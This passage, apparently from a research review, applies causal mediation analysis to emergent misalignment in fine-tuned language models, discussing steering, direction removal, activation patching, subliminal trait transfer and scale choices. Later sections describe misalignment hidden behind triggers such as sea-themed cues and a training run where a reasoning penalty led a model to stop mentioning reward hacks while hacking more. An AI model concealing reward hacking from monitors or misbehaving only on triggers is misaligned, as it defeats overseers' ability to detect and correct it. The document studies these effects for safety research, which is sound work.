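Ordinary training then moves c to c*. If the researcher adds a constant s to the coordinate during training, the loss becomes ½(c + s − c*)², and training moves c to c* − s. The steering supplies part of the shift, so the weights need to change less. If the researcher projects the coordinate out, the loss no longer depends on c, so c stays at 0. With c* = 3, the results are as follows.

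| Intervention during training | Coordinate after training, intervention off |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 2 | 1 |
| Add 5 | −2 |
| Project out | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 |

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. After ordinary training, a judge gave the model an average evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Adding the evil vector during training reduced the score to 33.3 at strength 2 and to 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

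They also measured the learning signal directly, as the cosine similarity between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. It was +0.012 before training, so the data pushed the model toward evil. Adding the vector at strength 2 reversed the push, changing the similarity to −0.021. After training, the steered model's own coordinate was 7.0 units below the original model's, while that of the model trained without steering was 5.7 units above it. The simple model predicts this for a dose larger than c*.

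However, the results agree only partly with the simple model, which implies that a dose of c* gives complete protection. On the evil data, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, which corresponds to c*, but the evil score was still 63.3 even at strength 1. At strength 2, the model's evil coordinate was below its starting value, but it still scored 33.3. Some of the trait must therefore have affected the answers without raising that coordinate, either through other directions that represent evil or through a path that bypasses the persona.

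In further experiments, Grant and colleagues forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to push the coordinate down at every layer. After one pass through the data, the evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 without intervention. Forcing the coordinate up made a model evil even on normal data, with a score of 97.7, but also made its answers much less coherent. When they deleted the component instead, the score was 89.6, almost the same as without intervention. As with Nadaf's filter on the weights, removing the persona from the learning signal did not stop training from producing the trait, because the activations could still change.

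Preventative steering can also interfere with the exposure. To check this, Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still have learned. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time after ordinary training, but only 50.8% after training with steering at strength 2. Part of the protection may therefore come from weaker learning in general. The protection is also uneven, since with a hallucination vector the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

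Penalizing the coordinate has been less successful than steering or projection. Chen and colleagues tried adding a penalty for movement along a trait direction, but Nadaf reports that the model learned to represent the trait along other directions instead. When this happens, the persona may have shifted even if the coordinate stays near its control value, and an analysis would wrongly count the persona's effect through those other directions as a direct effect. With Nadaf's projection, misalignment did not return in this way during the second pass through the data.

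### When steering away makes a model worse

The last row of the simple model's table predicts that subtracting the persona during training leaves the trained model with more of it. Drake and Eberstadt observed this in behavior when they fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while subtracting the misaligned persona direction from the activations. The rates below are averages over three seeds, except for the last cell, which gives the range across seeds.

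| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered away from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

The rate rose in every seed at both sizes. In the first 7B seed, it rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% with weaker steering and 51.2% with stronger steering. Steering along random directions lowered the rate, so steering of this strength seems to weaken the training somewhat regardless of direction. The persona-specific increase may therefore be larger than the difference from unsteered training. For the 32B model, the rate was 9.2 points higher than with unsteered training and 16.4 points higher than with random directions.

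Drake and Eberstadt interpret the increase as compensation. On their account, fitting the bad advice requires some movement toward the persona, and the subtraction moves the model away from it, so training has to move the model further to reach the same point. If they are right, the steered model's persona coordinate, measured with the steering off, should end up higher than that of a model fine-tuned on the same advice without steering.

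They also argue that the outcome depends on the data. In their view, the persona is a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, so blocking it makes the model learn the skill another way. With bad medical advice, the persona is part of the solution, so training counteracts any pressure to remove it. Nadaf argues instead that the outcome depends on the operation used to block the persona. Projection sets the coordinate to zero however much training shifts it, so there is nothing to compensate for, whereas a larger shift can always cancel a fixed subtraction.

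The evidence somewhat favors Nadaf's explanation, because projection prevented misalignment from financial and sports advice, which are as openly harmful as the medical advice, though those runs used LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf also cites a case where Drake and Eberstadt's own projection reduced misalignment from bad medical advice from 21.4% to 9.8%, but they applied it after training, when the model could no longer adapt to it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare projecting out a direction with subtracting it in otherwise identical runs, on both insecure code and medical advice. Subtraction should reduce misalignment from insecure code if the data matter most, and increase it if the operation matters most.

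Compensation also changes how to interpret an earlier null result. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model toward the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code and found a misalignment rate of 0.50%, the same as without steering. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training cannot install the misaligned persona. But if training compensates for the steering, the model should learn less of the persona, and a rate of 0.50% could hardly fall further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a persona shift is enough to cause misalignment.

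In a mediation analysis, a fixed steering vector pushes the persona in one direction but does not hold it at a chosen value. The model can compensate during training and move the persona against the push in every run, which an encouragement design assumes does not happen. A researcher who recorded only the steering dose would then wrongly conclude that less persona causes more misalignment. Measuring the persona coordinate after training, with the steering off, would show which way the persona had moved.

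## Adding or removing the persona after training

Blocking the persona during training can stop a model from learning its task. Researchers avoid this problem by changing the finished model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights, as in Nadaf's test that removed 36% of the misalignment. These experiments are narrower than the training experiments because they measure only how much of the difference in behavior between two finished models passes through the persona coordinate.

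Let a = 0 be the control model's weights and a = 1 the weights after training on bad data. M(a) is the persona coordinate that weights a produce on a given text, and Y(a, m) is the behavior of weights a when that coordinate is set to m. To divide the difference in behavior, a researcher needs the mixed cases Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), in which each set of weights runs with the other's persona coordinate.

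| Intervention | Counterfactual it computes |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction from the fine-tuned model | Y(1, 0), with the coordinate at zero instead of M(0) |
| Add the direction to the control model | Y(0, m), at a dose m that the researcher chooses |
| Transplant the direction into another model | Y(0, m) for a different unit |
| Copy control activations into the fine-tuned model | Y(1, M(0)), where M is whatever the researcher copies |
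| Copy fine-tuned activations into the control model | Y(0, M(1)), with the same condition |

### Removing the direction

Soligo and colleagues used nine rank-1 adapters to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, and 11.25% of its answers were misaligned. Removing each layer's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 0%, and removing a single direction lowered it to 1%. Removing the same single direction from a model trained on extreme-sports advice lowered that model's rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

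Drake and Eberstadt, whom Nadaf cites, found a smaller reduction in their removal experiment on a model trained on bad medical advice. The table also includes the experiment's controls.

| Direction removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in the most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| Random | about 22% |
| The model's own, at every layer | 3.1%, with less coherent answers |

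Removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model did not help, so the reduction depended on using the model's own direction.

Removal sets the coordinate to zero rather than to its value in the original model, and another experiment by Soligo and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained a model with just one rank-1 adapter, at layer 24, which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations at that layer and changes nothing before it. Removing the misalignment direction from this vector therefore gives the coordinate at layer 24 exactly the value it would have in the original model on the same text. This reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the direction from the activations themselves, including the original model's contribution, reduced it by 76%.

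With the original model as the control, about 30% of the effect passes through this coordinate at this layer, whereas the usual removal experiment would give an estimate of 76%. The coordinate could still shift at later layers, so the share for the whole network may be higher.

### Adding the direction

Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona feature makes the original GPT-4o misaligned, and that subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The other nine features they selected had the same two effects. They added or subtracted each feature at the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. But no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than strengthen one feature.

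Vetter and colleagues chose doses by the same rule. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "uncensored" assistant raised the misalignment rate from near zero to 62%. Fine-tuning produced a rate of at most 35% in any of their four models. They also steered each of the other three models with 50 random features, drawn from those that had grown most during fine-tuning. The best coherent dose of a random feature gave an average misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by meaning.

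The steered Gemma model presented itself as a "harmful assistant" and sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical, so it did not necessarily behave like a fine-tuned model. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest feature failed to realign the fine-tuned models across all three training subjects, although subtracting another feature in Gemma 2 brought the misalignment rate close to 1%.

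### Transplanting the direction

Steering a model with a direction taken from its own fine-tune does not show whether the direction has any effect outside that family of fine-tunes. Drake and Eberstadt therefore transferred directions between models that shared only their pretraining. Across three training seeds, the transferred directions produced a misalignment rate of 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length.

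They also ran larger tests with one seed. Injecting a direction from an instruction-tuned model into the base model gave a rate of 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% with no injection. Injecting a direction from the base model's fine-tune into a model trained on secure code gave 3.35%, compared with 0.05% for a random direction and 0.15% with no injection. The effect on the base model also appeared on 20 questions not used to find the direction, where the rate was 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction.

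The average excludes a fourth seed because its fine-tuned model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, which was too few to estimate a direction. The 2.83% therefore applies only to runs that had become clearly misaligned.

The result also depends on which model receives the direction. Adding the same kind of direction to the ordinary instruction-tuned model produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while a persona vector built without using a misaligned fine-tuned model produced 11.5% misaligned answers at the same strength. The insecure-code training started from the instruction-tuned model, so that model is more relevant to a mediation analysis than the base model.

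Adding the independently built vector could cause misalignment in every recipient, but removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not lower that model's misalignment rate, which was 21.0% before removal and 27.3% after. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 10.1%. Removing the independent vector at every layer did lower the rate to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were then coherent prose. About 29% of that prose was still misaligned, so the lower rate mostly reflects broken answers.

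### Copying activations between models

Researchers can also copy activations from one finished model into the other. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time and measures how the model's preference between a good and a bad answer changes. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), "causal mediation analysis" is one of several names for this kind of copying, and the results can depend on the metric. For example, measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the behavior.

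Copying activations from another model removes the need to choose how much to add or subtract. In each of three fine-tuned models, Haseeb and Tahir took the five attention heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's. They compared this with replacing the outputs of ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
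|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each replacement gives Y(1, M(0)), where M is the output of the five heads. If the original model's rate was close to zero, these heads mediate about 41%, 75% and 73% of the three effects. The estimates are rough because each rate comes from 144 answers to nine questions. Coherence did not fall after the replacements, but the heads may also carry information unrelated to the persona.

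*KV-Cache Patching* copies much more, namely the cache of keys and values through which later words draw on earlier ones at every layer. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 7.2%. The original model's rate rose from 0% to 4.8% when it answered using the fine-tuned model's cache, so the pure indirect effect through the cache is 67% of the total effect. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's cache removed most of its misalignment, so the total indirect effect is larger. Neither effect can be attributed to the persona alone, because the cache holds everything the model has computed from earlier text.

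The study's comparisons in both directions also show how the decompositions can give different results. Llama could reason step by step using either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights. When either one fully produces a behavior, the pure indirect effect is 100% and the total indirect effect is 0%. Misalignment in Qwen needed both the cache and the weights when the copied cache left out the last token of the prompt, which reverses these percentages. Because that one token made such a difference, averaging a persona coordinate over a whole prompt could miss where it matters.

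A hybrid of two models can behave unlike either. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied the model Apertus before and after instruction tuning, which lowered one of its scores from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying some of the tuned model's activations into the original model lowered the score to −0.48, a drop almost twice as large as the one from tuning. This could be because other parts of the tuned model raise the score, or because the tuned model's activations don't match the original model's weights.

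### Why sufficient and necessary do not give a share

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose steering along the persona direction raises the control model's misalignment rate to 40%, and removing the direction lowers the fine-tuned model's rate from 20% to 0%. Researchers would usually call the direction both sufficient and necessary. Two very different cases fit these results. In both, the coordinate along the direction is 1 in the control model and 3 after training on bad data.

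| Case and weights | Removed (0) | Control value (1) | Bad-data value (3) | Steered (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, control | 0% | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| A, bad data | 0% | 18% | 20% | not tested |
| B, control | 0% | 0% | 18% | 40% |
| B, bad data | 0% | 2% | 20% | not tested |

Returning the fine-tuned model's coordinate from 3 to 1 removes 2 points in case A and 18 in case B. By either decomposition, the persona mediates 10% of the effect in case A and 90% in case B. Steering and removal cannot distinguish the cases because they set the coordinate to 6 and 0, respectively, rather than 1.

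The same caution about dose applies to the feature that produced 62% misalignment in Gemma. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related distinction between finding a variable that can be used to control a concept and showing that the model itself uses that variable.

Removing the persona can also overstate its share by damaging something that misaligned answers need, such as fluency. It can understate the share if other components compensate, as in *The Hydra Effect*, where later layers partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. Substitutes can also develop during training. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a model was trained on financial advice with a penalty meant to block misalignment at layer 20, but its misalignment rate climbed back to about 32% over two passes through the data. Copying in the original model's activations for the prompt weakened the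 returning misalignment, though the study treats this as weak evidence.

### Multiplying path coefficients

Regression-based mediation does not set the mediator. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied it to a steering experiment. They made Gemma 3 27B more or less confident while it answered multiple-choice questions, with the option to abstain. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence.

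They measured two mediators. M₁ is the shift in probability away from abstaining and toward the best real answer, and M₂ is the change in how the model turns a given confidence into a decision. Leaving out error terms, the equations are

M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X,

logit P(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂,

logit P(abstain) = cX,

where X is the steering strength and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying a by b gives the effect along each path. The total effect, c, was −0.82.

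| Path | Effect | Divided by c |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, a₁b₁ | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Decision rule, a₂b₂ | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct, c′ | −0.32 | 39% |
| Sum | −1.09 | 133% |

The two mediated shares add up to 93.3% of c and the direct path is another 39%, so the parts total about 132%. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the parts do not add up to c on the logistic scale and argue that their relative sizes remain meaningful. But dividing by the sum of the parts instead of by c would lower the share for confidence from 67% to 50%.

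The mismatch can arise without any confounding. Suppose that steering raises the logit of abstaining by exactly 1 on every question. On half the questions the logit goes from −2 to −1, so the probability rises from 12% to 27%. On the other half it goes from 2 to 3, so the probability rises from 88% to 95%. The average probability rises from 50% to 61%, a change of only 0.45 in the logit. A regression that omits the difference between questions therefore gives a smaller coefficient than one that includes it. Similarly, c comes from a regression without the mediators, while c′, b₁ and b₂ come from one that includes them.

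The method also needs assumptions that copying does not. Its equations assume that steering and the mediators do not interact. Multiplying average coefficients also runs into the causal-chain problem if the questions where steering changes confidence most are not the ones where confidence most affects abstention. The method further assumes that nothing besides steering affects both a mediator and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues compared each question with its own unsteered result, and adjusting for difficulty changed the share attributed to confidence only slightly, to 71.0%. But these steps cannot correct for other internal changes that steering causes.

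A further problem is that the mediators are close to the outcome. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. M₁ measures the change in the gap between these probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues calculated M₂ from the abstention decisions, as the change in abstention at a fixed level of confidence. When confidence is the mediator, that change would normally count as part of the direct effect.

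### A test at the natural dose

A more informative experiment would give one finished model the other's own persona coordinate. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for prompts. It tests three interventions on a shuffled prompt: adding an average steering vector, adding the same vector rescaled to the size of the change that the correct prompt makes, and inserting the correct prompt's own activation. For two fine-tunes, a researcher could copy persona coordinates as in the twin-run design, but between finished models, as one generates an answer and the other processes each word. Copying in each direction gives Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)), and the unaltered models give Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)). In all four cases, the researcher would measure the misalignment rate, coherence and an unrelated skill.

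Several controls would help interpret the results. Copying a model's coordinate back into the same model should change nothing, and Haseeb and Tahir confirmed this for their method. Copying the coordinate along random directions would test whether any direction has the same effect. But random directions usually capture very little, as in Nadaf's experiment, so the researcher should also add random vectors that match the length of the persona change at each token. Copying between two control models trained with different seeds would show whether mixing models is itself disruptive.

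The researcher should also check that the altered activations look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the lengths of activations before and after its interventions. The ratios ranged from 0.91 to 1.10, similar to the range of 0.90 to 1.11 between ordinary trials. This check helps rule out gross disruption, but a dose can keep activation lengths within the normal range and still be larger than the shift that training caused.

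Haseeb and Tahir's experiment has many of these features, including natural values and random controls. However, it replaced the heads' whole outputs with those from the original model, so the effects it measured may include changes that any medical fine-tune would cause. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on harmless medical advice, and a repeat of the medical experiment could take its replacement values from that model.

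## Other pathways, hidden behavior and the choice of outcome measure

Copying a persona coordinate at its natural value measures only the pathway through that coordinate. The direct effect includes every other pathway, so it can combine several different processes. Bad data may weaken a model's earlier safety training and teach it a narrow skill, and a dataset can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text.

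Drake and Eberstadt looked for two of these processes in the same checkpoints. In one, which they call erosion, the model drifts back toward its unaligned base version. In the other, training strengthens the persona direction. Erosion was large but, unlike the persona shift, not specific to emergent misalignment. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so holding the persona coordinate fixed would not directly undo the erosion. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other causally, because a model that refuses less writes more harmful text, and that text can then move the persona.

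### Effects along chosen paths

Let A be the exposure, as before. Let L be 1 if a run ends with weakened refusals, and M be 1 if the misaligned persona is active. If L also affects M, bad data can reach the outcome Y along four paths:

- A → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → M → Y

A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the exposure switches from control to bad data along some of these paths only. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe how to exclude a path by fixing the value that enters one of its arrows. Every combination then has the form

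Y(a₁, L(a₂), M(a₃, L(a₄))),

where a₁ to a₄ set the exposure along the four paths in the order listed. The effect along the third path alone is

E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))] − E[Y(0)].

L has its control value in both places, so researchers can estimate this effect if the variables share no unmeasured causes. The full effect through the persona also includes the fourth path:

E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(1)))] − E[Y(0)].

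Here L must have its bad-data value where it affects the persona and its control value where it affects the answers directly. Causal theorists call such a variable a recanting witness. It makes the effect unidentifiable, even from controlled experiments on every variable.

Suppose refusals are weak in 20% of control runs and 60% of bad-data runs, the persona is active exactly when refusals are weak, and a run misbehaves only if both conditions hold. In the mixed case, a run misbehaves only if its refusals would be weak under both datasets. The share of such runs could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and separate experiments on the two datasets would give the same results for any share in that range. Unlike an epidemiologist, a fine-tuning researcher could find the share by training each seed on both datasets and counting the seeds that end with weak refusals both times.

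Even with results for every mixed case, there would be no unique way to divide the effect among the paths. Four paths can switch from control to bad data in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each path's share may depend on the order. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they study several mediators. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, consider how heavy drinking raises blood pressure through body mass index, a liver enzyme and other routes. They note that earlier work had almost always studied one mediator or treated several as a single block.

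### Shifting several mediators at random

Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel proposed an alternative in 2017, which extends interventional effects to several mediators. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, apply it to neural networks and write the total effect (TE) as

TE = DE + IE₁ + … + IE_J + IE_μ.

DE is the direct effect, each IE_j is the indirect effect through one of the J mediators, and the last term, IE_μ, is a remainder. The analyst does not need to know which mediators cause which others.

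To calculate an IE_j, the analyst draws each mediator separately from its own distribution and shifts one of those distributions from control to exposed. Drawing the mediators separately breaks any link between them, and the remainder accounts for the effect of that link. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, which studied depression and body mass index as mediators, explains that the remainder is generally zero when the mediators are independent given the exposure and confounders.

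With fine-tuning, the remainder could be large. Suppose bad data weaken refusals and activate the persona in the same half of the runs, while control data do neither. After training on bad data, the misalignment rate is 40% if both changes occur and zero otherwise, so the total effect is 20 points. If we draw refusals from the bad-data runs but leave the persona inactive, the rate stays at zero. If we then draw the persona independently from the bad-data runs, both changes occur in only a quarter of cases and the rate rises to 10%, leaving a remainder of 10 points.

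| Component | Refusals shifted first | Persona shifted first |
|---|---|---|
| Through weakened refusals | 0 points | 10 points |
| Through the persona | 10 points | 0 points |
| Remainder | 10 points | 10 points |

Half of the effect cannot be attributed to either mediator, and the other half depends on the order. Rountree and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training their network so that the concepts' contributions add together, which ordinary fine-tuning does not encourage. Researchers could follow *Mediation Analyses of the Mechanisms by Which Socioeconomic Status, Comorbidity, Stroke Severity*, which estimates the effect of shifting four mediators together, then each one separately, and finally of changing only their interdependence. The joint effect does not depend on the order, and in the example it is the full 20 points.

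### Bad data from four subjects

The parts of a dataset can also interact. Nadaf trained an adapter on a mixture of bad data from four subjects, totaling 230,447 tokens, and this raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. Nadaf also trained four other adapters on one subject each, using as many tokens as that subject had in the mixture.

A typical single-subject adapter raised this log-probability by about 118 nats, so the four separate effects sum to roughly 470, far more than the mixture achieved. Nadaf argues that this sum is the wrong comparison because the measure saturates and no single adapter could reach that total. Nadaf instead compares the mixture with a merged adapter, made by adding the four adapters' weights together without further training. The merged adapter raised the log-probability by 115.6 nats, and the mixture raised it by 12.6 more. By this standard,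 training on the subjects together had more effect than combining adapters trained on each one separately.

The excess is small, about a tenth of the mixture's total effect and well below the threshold Nadaf set in advance. The judged answers are not clear evidence of it either, because chance could explain the difference between the mixture's misalignment rate of 26.9% and the single-subject average of 15.4% (p = 0.15). A mixture of just code and financial advice had a misalignment rate of 41.0%, although pairs involving code showed no excess in log-probability.

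### Traits in harmless-looking data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. Askin and colleagues describe the original demonstrations, in which a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that loved owls came to prefer owls, and students trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned. The researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of the trait. Later work traced the transfer to a small set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions.

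In their teacher-student experiments, Askin and colleagues also varied the text while keeping the misaligned teacher fixed, for instance by using replies written by a different model. The text controlled how much misalignment the student acquired, but where it appeared depended on the teacher, and it was strongest on the task for which the teacher had learned to misbehave.

This complicates splitting a dataset by meaning. If a misaligned model wrote both the bad replies and the harmless control replies, the control could pass on some misalignment, and the comparison would then understate the effect of the bad data. If an aligned model wrote only the control, the comparison would mix the effect of the content with the effect of the model that wrote it. The model that wrote the replies is therefore part of the exposure, and researchers should use the same aligned model for both datasets. Askin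 and colleagues measured the students' answers but not their activations, so it is unclear whether subliminal misalignment passes through a persona shift.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

Fine-tuning can change a model even when its total effect on the test questions is zero. *Conditional misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the researchers added a reference to the sea.

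| Question | Standard version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The contrast was greater for insecure code mixed with ordinary chat data. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as a Python string, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same system prompt but only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. Models trained on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code could also pass the standard test but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

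The cue is a moderator, like a prompt's distance from the training data. The persona may shift only when the cue is present, so the total effect and the mediated share must both be reported for a stated set of prompts. On the standard questions, which lack the cue, the total and mediated effects would both be zero, so the proportion mediated would be undefined.

Random sampling may not find the problem either. If 1% of users' prompts contain a cue and a quarter of the answers to those prompts are misaligned, the overall rate is 0.25%. A test with 800 randomly chosen prompts would have about a 13% chance of finding no misaligned answers.

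The educational version of the insecure-code dataset also has this weakness. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained on it showed significant misalignment when test prompts resembled the educational requests. The earlier estimate that the stated purpose accounts for nearly all of the effect therefore applies only to prompts without that resemblance. Conditionalization in inoculation prompting can hide misalignment in the same way. Nadaf found a related sign in the model with persona directions removed from its output matrices. An inoculation-style prompt raised the model's preference for misaligned answers above Nadaf's threshold for the return of misalignment, though the test used only one steering dose.

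### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Training can also change what a model reveals about its behavior more than it changes the behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while hacking-associated features in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

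If we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, we can estimate how many the model mentioned. For every 100 hacks at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end, it would have mentioned about 80 out of 126 and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by about 10%. A researcher who used hacking-related words as the outcome would have concluded that training slightly reduced hacking.

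In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could affect the measurement of a mediator. Under such a penalty, the o3-mini models that referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning might have stopped mentioning it even though the persona had not changed.

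### Counting only coherent answers

Fine-tuning changes which answers are coherent, so calculating the misalignment rate only among coherent answers conditions on a consequence of the exposure. A medical trial that compared blood pressure only among survivors would have the same problem, because a drug that kept frail patients alive would change who was in the comparison.

Intervening on the persona can also affect coherence, and therefore the mediated share. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in each case.

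| Data and persona | Coherent answers | Coherent and misaligned | Rate, all answers | Rate, coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control data, control persona | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Bad data, control persona | 40 | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| Bad data, shifted persona | 80 | 20 | 20% | 25% |

Returning the persona to its control value removes 16 of 20 points if we count all answers, so the persona shift mediates 80% of the effect. If we count only coherent answers, it removes 15 of 25 points, or 60%.

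Using all answers as the denominator avoids the selection, but we still don't know how many of the incoherent answers would have been misaligned if the intervention had not garbled them. In the second row, anywhere from none to all of the 60 incoherent answers might have been misaligned, so the rate could have been between 4% and 64%. When an intervention garbles this many answers, we can learn little about mediation with either denominator.

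In Nadaf's steering experiment, the two rates diverged widely at the first dose above the usable range. The misalignment rate among all answers fell because so few answers were coherent, but 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. A stronger persona would therefore seem less harmful if all answers were counted, but more harmful if only coherent ones were.

Refusals can create a similar selection problem. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as an aligned answer when they measure behaviors such as giving dangerous information, but exclude refusals when they measure deception and three other behaviors. If bad data make a model refuse less often, the deception rate after training includes questions the original model would have refused. Domingues and colleagues therefore report refusals and coherence alongside each rate.

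### The same runs on different scales

The excess in Nadaf's mixture experiment changes sign depending on the outcome measure. The 12.6-nat excess is based only on the log-probability of misaligned answers, while the margin also subtracts the log-probability of aligned ones.

| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on four subjects together | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
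| Four single-subject adapters merged | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Difference | +12.6 | +21.8 | −9.2 |

Training on the subjects together made misaligned answers more probable than merging did, but it raised the probability of aligned answers even more. Both differences are statistically reliable. Nadaf chose the first measure before the experiment, which protects against picking the more striking result afterward but does not make it the better measure of misalignment. Compared with the harmless mixture instead of the merged adapter, training on the subjects together produced a positive excess on both measures, 13.0 and 6.3 nats.

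Measuring effects in log-odds or probits also changes the proportion mediated, as using ratios did in the invented fine-tuning example that introduced the natural effects. The table shows the proportion mediated after converting that example's four average misalignment rates (1.0%, 3.9%, 12.0% and 24.8%) to each scale.

| Scale | Total indirect effect, share of total | Pure indirect effect, share of total |
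|---|---|---|
| Rate | 88% | 46% |
| Log-odds | 60% | 75% |
| Probit | 66% | 70% |

The two decompositions differ by 42 percentage points on the rate scale because the data and the persona interact, but by only 4 on the probit scale, where the interaction almost disappears. Whether the data and the persona interact therefore depends partly on the scale, so anyone claiming that they act independently has to specify which scale they mean.

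Rates are usually best for judging risk because they measure how often a model gives harmful answers. They also work when a control gives no misaligned answers, whereas log-odds and probits would be infinite. Probits may be more useful for comparing training settings, since Mukherjee and colleagues found roughly straight lines on that scale. Using a different scale for each study, or choosing one after seeing the results, would make the proportions impossible to compare.

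### Judge errors and differences between seeds

Judge errors do not necessarily bias a mediated share. If p is the true misalignment rate, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p),

where s is the share of misaligned answers that the judge detects and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as misaligned. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, true rates of 0%, 4% and 20% become 1.0%, 4.6% and 18.8%. The first and last are the control and bad-data rates, and the middle one is the rate with bad data and the control persona. The mediated share is still 80%, because the errors shrink every difference by the same proportion.

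The errors no longer cancel if they depend on the data or the persona. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in the middle case, perhaps because more of them contain code, the measured rate there rises to 8.4% and the mediated share falls to 58%. Such differences are plausible. Drake and Eberstadt scored 400 answers from one model in two ways. The misalignment rate was 4.8% of all answers with the first method and 4.0% with the second, because the first also counted answers in the form of code. Checking a judge against human ratings therefore requires answers from every case in the analysis, including those with altered activations.

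An accurate judge can also miss differences in the kind of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate but quite different levels of behaviors such as deception and discrimination. If blocking the persona removed all the deception and none of the discrimination, a single mediated share would not describe the effect on either behavior.

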